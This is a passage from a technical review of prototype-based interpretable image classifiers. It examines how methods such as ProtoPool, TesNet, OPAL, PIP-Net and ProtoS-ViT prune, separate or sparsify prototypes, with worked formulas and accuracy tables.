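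ProtoPool cuts the total number of prototypes to a tenth, but each species still has up to ten. The 200 species have 2,000 prototype slots in total, so each prototype fills a slot for about ten species on average.

### How sharing changes the meaning of a contribution

Sharing prototypes makes it easier to compare two species but harder to read either species' list alone. Rymarczyk and colleagues illustrate ProtoPool with a figure of two yellow birds, the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler. It shows four prototypes of yellow feathers that both species use and, for each species, three prototypes of heads and wings that the other does not use.

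Suppose every prototype has a weight of 1 for the species that use it, and the four yellow ones each score 4.0 on a photograph. They add 16 points to both logits, so the difference between the logits depends only on the six unshared prototypes. A reader who sees only the prothonotary warbler's list would find yellow feathers near the top, although they do not help to rule out Wilson's warbler. In ProtoPNet, each species would have its own seven prototypes, and the same comparison would have 14 terms.

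A shared prototype affects the comparison between two species if refitting gives it a different weight for each. With weights of 1.2 and 1.0, a yellow-feather prototype that scores 4.0 adds 4.8 points to the first species' score but only 0.8 points to the difference between the two. The 4.8 points measure the evidence that the bird is yellow, and only 0.8 of them favor the first species over the second.

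The pictures can also be confusing because ProtoPool projects a prototype onto the nearest patch from any species that uses it. An explanation for Wilson's warbler may therefore show a feather from a prothonotary warbler. This is reasonable if the feathers look alike, but the reader has to judge which property the two birds share.

Some measurements suggest that pooled prototypes are less consistent. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports the purity of several networks on the bird photographs, where purity is the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that show the same labelled body part. On the test photographs, average purity was 0.46 for ProtoPNet, 0.43 for ProtoPShare and 0.36 for ProtoPool, and individual prototypes varied by about 0.2 around these averages. ProtoPool differs from ProtoPNet in other ways besides sharing, so its lower purity may have another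 cause. The small difference between ProtoPShare and ProtoPNet is more informative, because ProtoPShare's prototypes come from a trained ProtoPNet.

### Deleting prototypes that are rarely used

Unused prototypes are easy to find in a network that picks a single best match for each part of its input. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) introduces ProtoryNet, a text classifier that compares every sentence with 200 prototypes and keeps only the most similar one. A recurrent network then combines these matches in order. Using one prototype per sentence instead of all 200 lowered accuracy by about 1%.

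Hong and colleagues then deleted the prototypes that were rarely or never the best match for a sentence, and retrained the network. This cut the number of prototypes by about 90%, to about 20 per dataset, and accuracy stayed the same. Explanations of individual decisions hardly got shorter, because the explanation of a ten-sentence review already used at most ten prototypes.

Pruning by use incidentally removes some duplicates. When a rarely used prototype is removed, its sentences match the next most similar one. But if two near-copies each match many sentences, both remain. The method does not transfer directly to ProtoPNet, where every prototype has a positive score on every photograph, so none is strictly unused. ProtoryNet's prediction comes from a recurrent network, so its explanations have no weighted sum that could be divided among the prototypes.

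In *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024) present ProtoFlow, which represents each prototype as a probability distribution over whole images. Each class is a mixture of several prototypes, and each prototype has a learned weight for its share of the class. ProtoFlow deletes prototypes whose weights fall below a threshold chosen by Otsu's method, which splits a set of numbers into two groups that differ as much as possible.

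The effect on accuracy depended on the dataset:

| Dataset | Prototypes deleted (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 54.0 | 99.39 | 96.26 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in 10 classes | 78.0 | 91.54 | 91.13 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes | 89.9 | 69.80 | 69.63 |

On CIFAR-100, nine out of ten prototypes had almost no effect on accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy fell by only about three points, but the error rate rose sixfold, from 0.61% to 3.74%.

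Carmichael and colleagues see the results on CIFAR-100 as support for their finding that ProtoFlow learns redundant prototypes. That finding comes from a diversity score, which measures how evenly the images are distributed over their most likely prototypes:

diversity = −Σⱼ f(j) × log f(j) / log(m)

Here f(j) is the fraction of images for which prototype j is the most likely, and m is the number of prototypes. The score is 1 if each prototype is the most likely for the same number of images, and 0 if a single prototype is the most likely for every image. ProtoFlow scored between 0.50 and 0.67 on the three datasets.

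A low score means that some prototypes are rarely used, not that they are duplicates. If only 10 of 100 prototypes were ever the most likely for an image, each equally often, the score would be log(10) / log(100) = 0.5, even if all 100 were different. The score could also be 1 for 50 pairs of near-copies, if the images were spread evenly over all 100 prototypes.

Duplicates can also distort pruning by mixture weight. Two near-copies with weights of 0.15 each act as one prototype with a weight of 0.30. A threshold of 0.2 would delete both, but merging them first would add their weights and keep the combined prototype.

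### Keeping ten weights per species

ProtoQuant learns its prototypes without class labels, so all species share them. Janusz and colleagues use a pretrained feature extractor and leave it unchanged. They assign each patch of the training images to the most similar vector in a list called a codebook, and move that vector closer to its patches. The codebook vectors are the prototypes, and a final layer with non-negative weights connects them to the classes.

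This layer works without a limit on the number of prototypes per species, but it spreads the evidence across many prototypes. With a ConvNeXt-Tiny feature extractor and 3,000 prototypes, ProtoQuant classified 87.76% of the bird photographs correctly. The researchers then kept only the largest weights for each species, set the rest to zero, and removed the prototypes whose weights were all zero. They also tested versions trained further after pruning.

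| Weights kept per species | Accuracy without further training (%) | Prototypes left | Accuracy with further training (%) | Prototypes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.76 | 3,000 | – | – |
| 50 | 85.12 | 2,724 | – | – |
| 20 | 77.48 | 1,954 | – | – |
| 10 | 67.21 | 1,286 | 86.07 | 1,498 |
| 5 | 56.14 | 786 | 78.24 | 786 |
| 1 | 31.26 | 185 | 42.03 | 182 |

The drop from 87.76% to 67.21% means that at least one photograph in five was classified correctly only with the smaller weights, which a list of ten prototypes can leave out. ProtoPNet may depend less on its small weights, because it trains ten prototypes specifically for each species. The experiment also ranked prototypes by weight, whereas an explanation usually ranks them by their contribution to the classification of one photograph.

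Further training recovered most of the loss. With ten weights per species, the network reached 86.07%, 1.7 points below the full version. Each logit is then a sum of at most ten contributions, all of which a reader can see. This shortens the explanation of a decision far more than it shortens the total list of prototypes, which still has 1,498 entries.

The species hardly share these prototypes, even though the design allows it. Ten weights for each of 200 species make 2,000 connections, or about 1.3 per prototype, compared with about ten in ProtoPool. More sharing would reduce the number of prototypes, but species also need prototypes that set them apart. In the extreme case, the version with one weight per species has 182 prototypes for 200 species, so some species must depend only on the same prototype. Among species that share a prototype, the one with the largest weight always gets the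 highest logit, so at least 18 species can never be predicted.

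## Experiments with training terms that keep prototypes apart

Pruning and merging remove duplicates that a network has already learned. Other researchers try to stop duplicates from forming, either by adding a term to the training loss or by fixing the prototypes' positions before training.

### A minimum distance between prototypes

*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProSeNet, a prototype network for sequences such as restaurant reviews, heartbeats and proteins. A recurrent network turns each sequence into one vector, and each prototype stands for a typical sequence. Similar or even identical prototypes often appeared when there were more than two or three times as many prototypes as classes, and ProtoPNet has ten times as many prototypes as classes.

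ProSeNet's diversity term adds a cost for every pair of prototypes that are too close:

Σ over pairs i < j of max(0, d_min − ‖p(i) − p(j)‖)²

Ming and colleagues set d_min to 1 or 2. With d_min = 1, the penalty is 1 for two identical prototypes, 0.25 for prototypes 0.5 apart, and 0.01 for prototypes 0.9 apart. Pairs more than 1 apart add no penalty. The sum includes pairs from different classes.

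d_min determines how much two prototypes' responses can overlap. ProSeNet's similarity score is e^(−d²), which is 1 for a perfect match. A sequence halfway between two prototypes scores 0.78 on both if they are 1 apart, and 0.37 if they are 2 apart.

Ming and colleagues trained two networks with 100 prototypes on restaurant reviews, one with the term and one without, and plotted every prototype's similarity to the test reviews. Without the term, most prototypes had nearly the same pattern of scores, while with it, different prototypes responded to different reviews. This is good evidence that the term reduces redundancy because it compares the prototypes' responses and not just their positions. The term also raised accuracy on proteins from 100 families for every number of prototypes they tried, and on reviews when there were many prototypes.

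Pushing prototypes apart can also push them away from the data. *ProtoryNet* (2020), the text classifier of Hong and colleagues, has a similar diversity term, and its prototypes tended to drift away from real sentences during training. It needed another term to keep each prototype near a real sentence. ProSeNet also includes a term for this purpose.

### A penalty on small angles

Image networks more often control the angle between prototypes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, introduced TesNet, which gives every prototype a length of 1 and uses the dot product of prototype and patch as the similarity. For each class, training adds the penalty

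‖PPᵀ − I‖²

where the rows of P are the prototypes of the class, I is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖² is the sum of all squared entries. The entries of PPᵀ are the dot products between prototypes. For two prototypes of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9, which is an angle of about 26°,

PPᵀ − I = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] − [[1, 0], [0, 1]] = [[0, 0.9], [0.9, 0]]

and the penalty is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. For a cosine of 0 it is 0. If all ten prototypes of a species had cosines of 0.9 with one another, the 90 off-diagonal entries would add up to 72.9. The penalty is therefore lowest when all prototypes of a class are orthogonal, that is, at right angles.

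The penalty is highest for exact copies but cannot separate them. For two prototypes at angle θ, it equals 2cos²θ, and its slope is −4 cosθ sinθ. The slope's magnitude is 1.57 when the cosine is 0.9 but 0 when the prototypes are identical. ProSeNet's term cannot separate identical prototypes either, because it pushes prototypes apart along the line between them, and identical prototypes have no such line. Both terms can keep prototypes from converging, but neither can separate copies that projection has made.

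Prototypes trained to be orthogonal may also stop being so after projection, which replaces them with feature vectors of patches from photographs. If these vectors have no negative entries, as in ProtoPNet, two of them are orthogonal only when they have no positive entries in the same position. Carretero and colleagues use this fact in a proof about their network, OPAL. Vectors from real patches are unlikely to meet this condition exactly.

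TesNet has a second term that separates species instead of the prototypes within a species. The ten prototypes of a species span a ten-dimensional subspace, and for every pair of species a and b the term rewards a large distance between the two subspaces:

−(1/√2) × ‖P(a)ᵀP(a) − P(b)ᵀP(b)‖

Each TesNet prototype is a vector of 64 or 128 numbers, depending on the feature extractor, so at most six or twelve species, respectively, could have mutually orthogonal subspaces. The term can move the subspaces of 200 species further apart but cannot make them all orthogonal.

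### What the two terms do to TesNet's accuracy

Wang and colleagues added the two terms one after the other. The table shows their accuracies, in percent, for cropped photographs of birds and for cars. The car results come from their supplement.

| Feature extractor | Birds: ProtoPNet | Birds: TesNet, neither term | Birds: angle penalty | Birds: both terms | Cars: neither term | Cars: angle penalty | Cars: both terms |
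|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 77.2 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 81.3 | 89.7 | 88.8 | 90.3 |
| VGG-19 | 77.6 | 79.8 | 80.3 | 81.4 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 90.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 90.2 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.2 | 81.6 | 80.3 | 82.7 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 92.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.0 | 83.4 | 84.1 | 84.8 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.8 | 82.6 | 83.0 | 84.6 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 92.6 |

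The angle penalty barely changed average accuracy, raising it by 0.15 points on birds and lowering it by 0.27 on cars. Wang and colleagues report a gain of up to 0.7 points on birds but do not mention the loss of 1.3 points with ResNet-152. The term that separates species raised accuracy by a further 1.6 points on birds and 1.3 on cars. This was TesNet's clearest gain from a training term, but the term does not address duplicates within a species and, like ProtoPNet's separation cost, may even encourage duplicates between species.

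The evidence that TesNet reduces redundancy is mostly visual. Charts of the cosines between prototypes show high values for ProtoPNet and low values for TesNet, even without the angle penalty, which lowers them a little further. The charts may exaggerate the difference, since ProtoPNet's cosines are high partly because its prototypes contain no negative numbers. Even two unrelated vectors with random entries between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75.

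TesNet may give readers a more varied explanation than ProtoPNet. For a photograph of a European goldfinch, ProtoPNet's three largest contributions (5.260, 5.089 and 4.575) all come from prototypes of the wing, while TesNet's come from prototypes of the wing (5.913), head (5.474) and plumage (5.338). Wang and colleagues selected this single photograph, so it illustrates the improvement but does not measure how often it occurs.

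### Prototypes with several moving parts

In *Deformable ProtoPNet*, Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2021) applied the penalty to the parts of prototypes. Each prototype has four or nine parts that can shift relative to one another, so that it fits a bird in different poses. Without a further term, several parts of a prototype often became duplicates, so they penalised the angles between all parts of all prototypes of a class. With ten prototypes of four parts each, the penalty covers 780 pairs per class, compared with 45 in TesNet.

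This penalty is also stronger per pair than TesNet's. Each of a prototype's four parts has a length of 0.5, so two parts with a cosine of 0.9 have a dot product of 0.225 and a penalty of 2 × 0.225² = 0.101. With a multiplier of 0.1, this adds 0.010 to the total loss. In TesNet, a pair with the same cosine has a penalty of 1.62, but the multiplier is only 0.0001, so it adds 0.00016. The other terms of the two losses also differ, so the ratio of about 60 is only a rough guide to how much more strongly this penalty pushes prototypes apart.

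Donnelly and colleagues tested the penalty with a ResNet-50 on uncropped bird photographs. They also varied the margin, which makes classification harder during training by inflating the similarity between the photograph and the prototypes of wrong species.

| Margin | Parts can move | Accuracy without angle penalty (%) | Accuracy with angle penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | 86.2 | 86.4 |
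| 0.1 | Yes | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| 0 | Yes | 86.1 | 85.2 |

The penalty hardly affected accuracy when the margin was used, but lowered it by 0.9 points without the margin, so the effect of such a term can depend on other settings. The table includes only accuracy, so it doesn't show how many duplicate parts the penalty prevented.

*Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; a different team from TesNet's) proposes ST-ProtoPNet, which gives each class two complementary sets of prototypes. Support prototypes lie near the boundary with other classes, and trivial prototypes lie far from it. For one sparrow species, a support prototype might show a head that resembles another sparrow species' head, while a trivial prototype might show a feature that few other birds have. The two sets differ in how close they are to other species,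 but they may still show the same parts of the bird. A reader also has to go through both sets.

### Why right angles do not ensure separate evidence

Two orthogonal prototypes can match the same patch. For example, the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but their dot products with the patch (3, 4) are 3 and 4, so both respond strongly to it. If prototypes and patches all have length 1, the squared similarities between a patch and a set of orthogonal prototypes add up to at most 1. This rules out two perfect matches, but two prototypes can still match the same patch fairly well, with a similarity of 0.71 each, and ten can each have a similarity of 0.32.

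Orthogonal prototypes can also respond to the same images. Let C be the covariance matrix of the patch vectors, which records how their entries vary together across photographs. At a given location, the scores of prototypes p and q have the covariance

pᵀCq

which can be large even if p and q are orthogonal. If both entries of a patch have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, the scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a correlation of 0.8. All orthogonal pairs have uncorrelated scores only if the entries of the patches are themselves uncorrelated and equally variable. Taking the highest score over all locations changes the numbers but does not remove the problem.

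Statistical independence is an even stronger condition than zero correlation. If one prototype scores 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and another scores 4, 2 and 4 respectively on the same photographs, their correlation is 0, but the first score determines the second.

The difference matters for the credit each prototype receives, because the instability of the final-layer weights depends on correlations between scores, not on angles between prototypes.

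### How much the matched regions overlap

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a ProtoPNet explanation in which three of the four most activated prototypes cover overlapping regions near a bird's wing, and none covers the legs or the tail. The following table shows the average overlap between the boxes around the prototypes' strongest responses in networks with five prototypes per species, with accuracy in brackets. All three feature extractors are vision transformers trained on unlabelled images.

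| Network | DINOv2, base size | DINOv2, small | DINO, base size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 88% (88.2%) | 83% (85.5%) | 93% (78.9%) |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 90% (88.1%) | 95% (85.5%) | 99% (81.7%) |
| TesNet | 18% (90.4%) | 19% (89.0%) | 18% (82.3%) |
| ProtoPool | 10% (89.9%) | 8% (87.4%) | 12% (78.2%) |
| Zhu and colleagues' network | 6% (90.8%) | 4% (88.2%) | 3% (86.9%) |

TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet both use an angle penalty between prototypes, but overlap is about 18% in TesNet and 90–99% in Deformable ProtoPNet. ProtoPool overlaps less than either without such a penalty, using only a term that discourages using one prototype twice for a class. TesNet's overlap also depends on the number of prototypes, rising to between 41% and 72% with three per species.

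These results do not show whether Deformable ProtoPNet's prototypes were orthogonal. Zhu and colleagues used each network's official code, but Donnelly and colleagues had chosen the penalty's strength for convolutional feature extractors. That strength may have been too low for the vision transformers.

For ProtoPNet with DINOv2 at base size, the overlap was 87.7% for boxes 36 pixels wide and 88.7% for boxes 90 pixels wide. Boxes around neighbouring cells would overlap much more when enlarged, so the small change suggests that most pairs of prototypes peak in exactly the same cell, while the others peak far apart.

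Low overlap alone does not make a good explanation, because prototypes scattered over the background would also overlap little. Zhu and colleagues therefore measured how well the combined regions highlighted by a species' prototypes match the bird's outline. With their loosest threshold for what counts as highlighted, the match was 74% for their own network, 43% for TesNet and 7% for ProtoPNet.

### Assigning patches to prototypes

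Zhu and colleagues achieve their low overlap with what they call non-parametric prototypes, which they compute from groups of patches instead of adjusting by gradient descent. They keep the feature extractor fixed while they remove the background patches and group the remaining patches of each species. Each patch must belong to exactly one prototype, and all prototypes must receive about the same number of patches. With 3,000 patches and five prototypes, for example, each prototype would receive about 600. Within these limits, the method looks for the assignment that gives the greatest total similarity between patches and prototypes. Each prototype then moves gradually towards the average of its patches.

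The equal shares prevent one prototype from taking all the patches, but they can cause repetition. If the wing covers 60% of the visible bird, three of the five prototypes would have to represent the wing. A small beak would have to share a prototype with other parts.

In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the prototypes and train a new block in the feature extractor. An additional contrastive cost pulls each patch towards its assigned prototype and away from the other prototypes of its species. They tested the parts of the method with five prototypes per species:

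| Version | Overlap (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints on the assignment | 50.5 | 9.3 |
| Background patches included | 7.3 | 64.3 |
| No second stage | 3.9 | 78.0 |
| Second stage without the contrastive cost | 19.6 | 90.8 |
| Full method | 3.3 | 91.0 |

Training the features for classification alone in the second stage raised the overlap to 19.6%, from 3.9% without that stage, even though the stage cannot move the prototypes and so leaves their distances and angles unchanged. Prototypes can therefore come to respond to the same regions without moving closer together. Adding the contrastive cost removed most of the overlap and slightly increased accuracy, from 90.8% to 91.0%.

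This result also fits ProtoPNet's training formulas, in which cross-entropy rewards every prototype of a species for matching the most distinctive patches. Even if the prototypes are fixed, the features can change so that more prototypes match the same part.

### Fixed prototypes and competition between them

OPAL, which Carretero and colleagues introduced in 2026, makes the prototypes orthogonal by design. With five prototypes for each of 200 bird species, the network produces 1,000 numbers for every location, one for each prototype. Each prototype is a fixed vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 in the other 999. Training changes only the features, so the prototypes cannot move closer together.

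A softmax at each location turns the 1,000 numbers into shares that add up to 1. A prototype's score is its highest share at any location. OPAL then scales the list of scores to length 1 and measures its distance to a fixed point for each species. Each point has the value 1/√5 in its species' five positions and 0 elsewhere. The nearest point belongs to the species whose five scores have the largest sum. A species' five prototypes therefore have equal weight in the decision, and there is no learned final layer that could weight them unevenly.

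Training toward the fixed points favors using all five of a species' prototypes. If the species' part of the scaled list has length r, its similarity to the fixed point is r when the five scores are equal and r/√5 (about 0.45r) when only one is nonzero. The similarity is also r when all five prototypes respond equally to the same patch, so the fixed points do not prevent this.

The softmax is meant to prevent that, and Carretero and colleagues tested it by removing it while keeping the prototypes orthogonal. They counted the different cells in which a species' prototypes had their highest response:

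collapse = 1 − (number of different cells − 1) / (number of prototypes − 1)

If five prototypes peak in three different cells, the collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 50%.

| Dataset | Collapse without softmax (%) | Collapse with softmax (%) | Accuracy without softmax (%) | Accuracy with softmax (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 77.3 | 1.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Cars | 78.7 | 1.4 | 85.5 | 90.3 |
| Cats and dogs | 93.2 | 1.0 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
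| Dog breeds | 93.6 | 4.9 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Flowers | 72.1 | 0.1 | 94.0 | 96.1 |

With the softmax, the five prototypes of a bird species peaked in an average of 4.9 different cells. Without it, the average was only 1.9, although the prototypes were exactly orthogonal. This is the clearest evidence that orthogonal prototypes can still respond to the same parts of an image.

The softmax formula allows one location to support several prototypes at once, although Carretero and colleagues say it prevents this. For example, five prototypes could each have a share of 0.2 at the same location. If no other prototype had a noticeable share anywhere, scaling the scores would give the same result as five separate perfect matches. Training therefore achieves the low collapse in practice, but the design does not guarantee it.

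The measure also counts neighbouring cells as different, so two prototypes on adjacent parts of a head would not count as collapsed.

Forcing prototypes to use different places creates another problem when a class has too many prototypes. In OPAL's explanations with one, three or five prototypes per class, the matched regions generally showed meaningful parts. With ten, a few prototypes began to match uninformative regions and sometimes the background. This observation comes from selected pictures, not a count, but it is what one would expect of surplus prototypes that can no longer be duplicates. Accuracy on the birds was 81.3% with one prototype per species, 85.2% with three, 85.6% with five and 84.5% with ten.

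### Whether the gains survive equal tuning

When accuracies come from different publications, a gain that seems to come from a training term may come from better tuning. OPAL with a ResNet-152 classified 80.7% of the cropped bird photographs correctly, 4.7 points more than the conventional network that Carretero and colleagues trained for comparison. Wang and colleagues' conventional ResNet-152 had already reached 80.8% on cropped photographs, so the two conventional networks differ by about as much as OPAL's apparent gain.

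Carretero and colleagues used the same training settings for OPAL and its conventional counterpart. The best learning rate or length of training can differ between two designs, so these settings may have suited one better than the other. Their comparison with other prototype networks is less controlled, because some of the accuracies for those networks come from earlier publications.

On the birds, more than half of TesNet's accuracy gain over ProtoPNet does not depend on its two terms for keeping prototypes apart. Full TesNet was on average 4.2 points more accurate than ProtoPNet, and the version without the angle penalty and the separation of species was 2.5 points more accurate. That version differed from ProtoPNet in using dot products instead of distances, among other changes.

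In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Moffett and colleagues (2024) introduced ProtoPNeXt, a common framework for training prototype networks, and examined the effect of tuning. They used an automated search to choose the original ProtoPNet's training settings and replaced its distance with a similarity based on angles. These two changes alone gave it the highest accuracy reported at the time for a prototype network on the bird photographs, with several feature extractors. Higher accuracy in a separately tuned network is therefore weak evidence that its additional training terms help classification.

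The angle penalty also shows no reliable gain in accuracy in the experiments that isolate it. Its effect ranged from −1.3 to +0.7 points in TesNet and from −0.9 to +0.2 in Deformable ProtoPNet. The reason to use such terms must therefore be that they reduce repetition. OPAL's softmax and Zhu and colleagues' contrastive cost have much larger effects on repetition, but in neither experiment were the versions with and without the term tuned separately.

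## Experiments with sparse final layers and single-prototype decisions

A network can also shorten its explanations by using fewer similarity scores in each decision. PIP-Net, ProtoS-ViT and QPM do this with a sparse final layer, ProtoTree with a series of yes-or-no tests, and ProtoSolo with one prototype per class.

### How PIP-Net scores a photograph

In PIP-Net, Nauta and colleagues treat each output channel of a convolutional network as one prototype and use no separate prototype vectors. A ConvNeXt-Tiny therefore has up to 768 prototypes, and a ResNet-50 up to 2,048. The output grid is also finer, with 26 × 26 or 28 × 28 cells instead of 7 × 7.

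As in OPAL, a softmax turns each cell's values into shares that add up to 1, and a prototype's similarity score is its largest share in any cell. The final layer multiplies these scores by weights that are zero or positive, then adds the results for each class. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 with weights of 5, 3 and 0 give a class 4.5 + 2.4 + 0 = 6.9 points.

The prototypes first train for ten epochs without class labels. The software makes two altered versions of each photograph, and each cell adds the cost

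−log(z′ · z″)

where z′ and z″ list the cell's shares in the two versions. If both versions assign the cell entirely to the same prototype, the cost is 0. If both split it evenly between the same two prototypes, the cost is 0.69, so training favours one prototype per patch. A second cost encourages every prototype to appear in each batch of photographs. Without it, the network could assign every patch to the same prototype. The whole network, including the final layer, then trains for 60 epochs with class labels.

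### How the logarithm affects the weights

During this second stage, PIP-Net replaces each class total T, the sum of weights times scores, by log(T² + 1) before applying the softmax. In the notation of Nauta and colleagues this is log((pw)² + 1). At test time the network uses T itself. Since e^log(T² + 1) = T² + 1, the training probability of class k is

(T(k)² + 1) / Σᵢ (T(i)² + 1)

Nauta and colleagues explain the purpose of the logarithm with three class totals of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1. An ordinary softmax gives the second class a probability of 98.3%. If that class is correct, removing all the evidence for the third class would lower the cross-entropy by only 0.011, so training puts little pressure on irrelevant weights. With the logarithm, the probability is 84.6%, and removing the same evidence lowers the cross-entropy by 0.090, which makes the pressure about eight times as strong.

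Because the total is squared, small weights spread over many classes add little. Suppose a prototype with a score of 1 has either a weight of 2 for one class or a weight of 0.2 for each of ten classes. A class without evidence counts as 0² + 1 = 1 in the formula. The large weight raises its class from 1 to 5, but each small weight raises its class only from 1 to 1.04. Together, the ten small weights add 0.4, a tenth of the 4 that the large weight adds.

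Within a class, though, the formula does not favour a few large weights over many small ones. Like ProtoPNet's training loss, it has the same value no matter how two copies of a prototype split their weight. The exact zeros probably come from the constraint against negative weights, since an update that would make a weight negative can leave it at zero.

With a ConvNeXt-Tiny, PIP-Net classified 84.3% of the bird photographs correctly. In the final layer, 99.3% of the weights were zero, leaving about five non-zero weights per species. On average, four prototypes supported the predicted species and ten supported at least one species. With a ResNet-50, accuracy was 82.0%, with five prototypes for the predicted species and 731 in all. These counts include only prototypes with a non-zero weight and a score above 0.1. Schlinge and colleagues ignored the weights in their comparison, which may partly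 explain why they reported a much higher local size of 68.

### Evidence for a class but never against it

Non-negative weights make a list of contributions easier to read because every term supports the class. Two nearly identical prototypes can no longer have weights of 5 and −3. Any terms left out of a shortened list can only add to the total, so the sum of the listed contributions never exceeds it.

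PIP-Net also avoids an ambiguity in ProtoPNet, where adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In PIP-Net's training formula, totals of 4 and 0 for two classes give probabilities of 94% and 6%, but totals of 6 and 2 give 88% and 12%. The size of a total therefore matters, and totals near zero for every class suggest that the photograph shows none of them. Nauta and colleagues tested this with a network trained on cats and dogs. With thresholds set to accept 95% of cat and dog photographs, the network accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs.

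The disadvantage is that a feature can't count against a class. Suppose two species have the same black wings, but only species A has red eyes. A negative weight could lower B's score when the eyes are red. Without one, the network might use these weights:

| Prototype | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Red eye | 1.0 | 0 |

If both prototypes have a score of 1, A wins by 2.0 to 1.5. If the eyes are not red, B wins by 1.5 to 1.0. Both decisions are correct, but B's explanation shows only a black wing, although B won because the eyes were not red.

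Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2024), in *ProtoS-ViT*, describe what may be a real case of this problem. Their network, which also has non-negative weights, learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The prototypes for pneumonia matched white regions inside the lungs, as a clinician would expect, but those for its absence lay outside the lungs and had no obvious clinical meaning. The researchers suggest that these prototypes only raise the score for healthy lungs, much as a constant term would. A reader would still see them listed as reasons for the diagnosis.

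### A higher exponent for retinal scans

*PiPViT* (Oghbaie, Araújo and Bogunović, 2025) adapts PIP-Net to cross-sectional scans of the retina. To reduce the influence of weak prototypes, it replaces the square in the training formula with a higher power, giving log(Tⁿ + 1), where T is a class's total. For two classes with totals of 3 and 0.5, raising n from 2 to 4 increases Tⁿ + 1 from 10 to 82 for the first class and reduces it from 1.25 to 1.06 for the second.

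The higher exponent suppresses weak classes, but it can give weak prototypes more influence. If a weak prototype adds 0.5 to a class that already has 3 points, the value rises from 10 to 13.25 with n = 2, but from 82 to 151 with n = 4. A higher exponent can also bring back the overconfidence that the logarithm was meant to prevent. For the totals of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, an exponent of 4 gives the second class 98.7%, slightly more than an ordinary softmax does.

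PiPViT's balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, averaged 88.8% over four datasets, compared with 83.5% for PIP-Net and 81.1% for ProtoPNet. PiPViT also uses a vision transformer and pretrains on scans at several resolutions, so these results do not show what the exponent contributes.

In another experiment, Oghbaie and colleagues tested redundancy more directly by measuring how well prototypes locate drusen, small deposits beneath the retina. They used average precision, which is 1 for perfect detection. ProtoPNet's most important drusen prototype scored 0.272, and adding the second raised this only to 0.273, so the second prototype provided almost no new information about where the drusen were. For PiPViT, adding the second prototype raised the score from 0.227 to 0.250.

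### Seven prototypes or fewer with ProtoS-ViT

Turbé and colleagues start ProtoS-ViT with 300 prototypes and use DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer, without training it further. As in PIP-Net, a softmax makes the prototypes compete for each patch. Small learned filters then process the distribution of each prototype's similarities over neighbouring patches, before the network takes the maximum.

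The main part of the sparsity cost applies to the contributions c(j):

(Σ |c(j)|)² / Σ c(j)²

The penalty is 16 / 16 = 1 for a single contribution of 4 and 16 / 4 = 4 for four contributions of 1. Unlike PIP-Net's formula, it favours a few large terms within a class. It is also lower when one of two copies gets all the credit (1) than when they split it evenly (2), which is not true of an L1 penalty.

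ProtoS-ViT classified 85.2% of the bird photographs correctly, using 39 prototypes in total and an average of six per decision. If each of the 200 species used six prototypes, an average of about 31 species would share each prototype. On cars, ProtoS-ViT reached 93.5% with 54 prototypes and an average of seven per decision, the highest average on any of the benchmarks. An ordinary linear classifier on DINOv2 was more accurate on birds, at 90.5%, but less accurate on cars, at 90.1%.

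Turbé and colleagues also tested variants of the network on the birds:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Prototypes in all | Prototypes per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.2 | 39 | 6 |
| Without the filters | 85.4 | 142 | 20 |
| L1 penalty on the weights instead of the sparsity cost | 84.6 | 44 | 7 |
| Second part of the sparsity cost ten times as strong | 86.7 | 113 | 4 |

Compared with an L1 penalty, the filters shortened the explanations far more than the special sparsity cost did. The last version was the most accurate and used the fewest prototypes per decision, but it had nearly three times as many prototypes in total. Shortening the explanation of one decision can therefore make the whole network take longer to explain.

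Even with so few terms, a prototype's contribution doesn't predict how much the total would fall if the part were missing. In FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, researchers can remove a beak or a wing without changing anything else. When Turbé and colleagues removed a part, its prototype disappeared from the explanation, but the contributions of the remaining prototypes rose, so the total fell by less than the missing contribution.

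### Fitting a sparse layer to existing features

General methods for sparse final layers work with any network that ends in a weighted sum. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep a trained network's features and fit a new final layer with an elastic net. This adds the penalty

λ × [α Σ |w| + ((1 − α) / 2) Σ w²]

where λ sets the overall strength and α divides it between the L1 and squared parts. The software fits a series of layers from very sparse to dense, using proximal steps that produce exact zeros. The researchers then choose the sparsest layer whose accuracy is within 5% of the best. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%, although each class used about 20 to 30 features instead of 2,048.

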